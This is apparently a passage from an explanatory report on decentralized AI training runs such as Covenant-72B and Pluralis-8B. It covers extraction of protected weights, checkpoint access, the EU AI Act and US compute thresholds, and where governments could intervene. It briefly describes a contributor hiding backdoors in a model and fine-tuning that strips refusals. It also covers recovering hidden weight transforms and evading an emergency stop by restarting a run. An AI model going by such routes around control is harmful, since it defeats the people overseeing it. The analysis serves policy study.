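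Another attack would avoid most of the repair work. If the same text passes through the network at two different times, the attacker can compare the two sets of activations and calculate the missing transforms. Long and colleagues call this impractical and easy to prevent, but acknowledge that it would cost the attacker almost nothing if it worked. The transforms also do not stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers.

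#### Pluralis's own copies

Avraham and colleagues write that in their system "no single party ever possesses the full weights", and present unextractable models as a way to extend this. They do not report applying that method's transforms in Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with AdamW. The published training tests of the transforms used Muon, an optimiser whose updates are unaffected by this kind of transform.

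Outside contributors could not have assembled the full model because they never received the first or last stage. But Pluralis's own machines covered all seven stages and saved a checkpoint to the company's cloud storage every 500 steps, or about 120 times during the run. Anyone with access to that storage account could have assembled the model, including an employee, a hacker or an official with a court order.

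Newcomers loaded their weights from the checkpoints, and the run could use them to recover from failures. A network without stored checkpoints would have to keep enough honest machines online at all times, because a stage would be lost if its last copy disappeared. Its operators would be giving up that means of recovery so that the weights would be harder to take.

### Weights that anyone can download

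Covenant-72B, by contrast, has public weights, so no one can recall it. Covenant AI could delete its official copy and a hosting company could take down others, but people who had already downloaded the files would keep them. Anyone can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, or run it where nobody monitors its use.

Because Covenant-72B is published, researchers can, without asking permission, search it for backdoors, measure what it knows about dangerous subjects, and test how it behaves after fine-tuning. Outsiders could only send prompts to an unextractable model and read its answers. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

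| | Can outsiders inspect the weights? | Who can stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights (Covenant-72B) | Yes | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Weights held by the organiser (Pluralis-8B) | Only with the organiser's permission | The organiser |
| Unextractable weights (proposed) | No | Enough machine owners acting together |

### Who is legally responsible

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Broadly, the provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name, even for free. Covenant AI fits that description well, because it designed the run, named the model and released it. A contributor who only rented out processors doesn't fit it, though one who later sold a modified version might.

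The provider is harder to identify when no company is behind the run. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that when several parties develop a model together, the coordinator will usually be the provider, and that officials must judge each case on its facts. For a network that runs from a smart contract, the coordinator might be the people who wrote the contract or the validators, or there might be no coordinator that a regulator can find.

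Much of what these laws require depends on how much compute was used to train a model. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a language model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶.

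| Threshold | Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³) | Pluralis-8B (3.1 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³, EU general-purpose model | Above | Below |
| 10²⁵, EU systemic risk | 21 times below | 320 times below |
| 10²⁶, California and New York | 210 times below | 3,200 times below |

The lightest European duties therefore probably apply to Covenant-72B if Covenant AI has made it available in Europe as part of a commercial activity. An open licence removes some paperwork, but providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Covenant AI can describe the text it assigned, but it cannot rule out that contributors also trained on other text, because Gauntlet tests only whether an update improves the model more on the assigned text than on random text.

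Open runs could reach the European threshold for systemic risk well before they reach the American ones. Epoch AI estimates that better compression and overlapping communication would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the European and American thresholds. California's definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated" the training of a frontier model, which would help the state apply its law to an organiser who supplied little of the hardware. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a network that pays its contributors in tokens might have no revenue of its own.

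The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but enforcement depends on what the provider can still do. Pluralis could comply, while Covenant AI could only stop distributing its own copies. If a network had no organiser and its weights could not be extracted, the Commission would have to reach the owners of enough machines to shut down a stage.

### Where governments could intervene

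Most proposals for controlling AI through computing hardware assume large, identifiable data centres. Shavit's plan, in which chips occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, would suit Covenant-72B's B200s. But more than half of Pluralis-8B's contributor machines had gaming cards, which millions of people own, and a rule covering every gaming card would also intrude on many people who never train a model. A frontier-scale run would be easier to find, because its hundreds of thousands of machines would leave traces in cloud accounts, network traffic and payments.

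Coordinators are the most practical target for regulation today. In both runs, a named company wrote the code and chose the data. A law could require such a company to test the model before releasing it, keep every submitted update for later audits, and retain the ability to pause the run. Storing the updates would have cost Covenant AI little. Such a law would not bind an anonymous organiser, and strict duties might lead some organisers to become anonymous.

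Storage companies have more immediate control. Every Covenant-72B update passed through Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing the contributors' accounts. But contributors could have moved to another provider within days, and a peer-to-peer design like Psyche's needs no central storage. Asking hosting companies to judge training runs would also give them power over lawful research.

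Payments are harder to replace. Contributors with expensive hardware need to turn tokens into money, usually through an exchange that governments can regulate. Cutting off the tokens that fund a run would not delete anything, but it would probably cause most paid contributors to leave. It would have little effect on volunteers, and Pluralis-8B reported no payments.

For unextractable models, Long and colleagues suggest that varied groups of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish regular measurements. They do not explain how these groups would stop a model if the owners who profit from it refused.

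### Less concentrated power, or fewer safeguards

Long argues for accepting these risks largely because he sees danger in leaving AI to a few companies. He imagines a school system in which most pupils learn from AI tutors built on the same few models. If a pupil asked whether oligopolies are bad, the tutor's answer would be shaped by companies that may be part of one. Small countries would depend on models trained elsewhere, under rules made by other governments. An open network would let them contribute computers and gain a share in the decisions. Long also expects cooperation to weaken the race between companies, because rivals would do better by training one large model together.

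The argument about dependence is strong, though published weights already reduce that dependence somewhat, since a small country can download Covenant-72B and adapt it. The argument about decisions is weaker. Long ties ownership to computing power, so a large company could gain a large share of the network by joining it. Bittensor's record is also discouraging, because a few wallets held most of the stake in its subnets. Networks can also compete with each other for contributors and investors.

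Open training removes the risk that a developer secretly poisons the model, but adds the risk that a contributor does. Long claims that open training removes the risk of poisoned models because everyone would know the data and the algorithm. But people can know both without knowing what contributors did, and the tests on backdoors suggest that one participant may be able to hide harmful behaviour in a model whose official data is clean.

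Critics of open networks can point out that, after training, a company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, correct faults, and withdraw a harmful model. If the weights are public, anyone determined to avoid these protections can bypass most of them. An unextractable model could keep some of them, because outsiders could not fine-tune it and its owners could agree on rules. But the owners' income would depend on keeping the model running, which could tempt them to do so even if it were harmful. A company has the same temptation, although regulators can locate it.

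One compromise would be to give several independent bodies joint control of an emergency stop and require, for example, five of seven to agree before using it. No single company or government could then end a run alone. But contributors would have to trust those bodies, and participants could get around the stop by restarting a copy of the run without it, which the network's code could not prevent if the weights were public.
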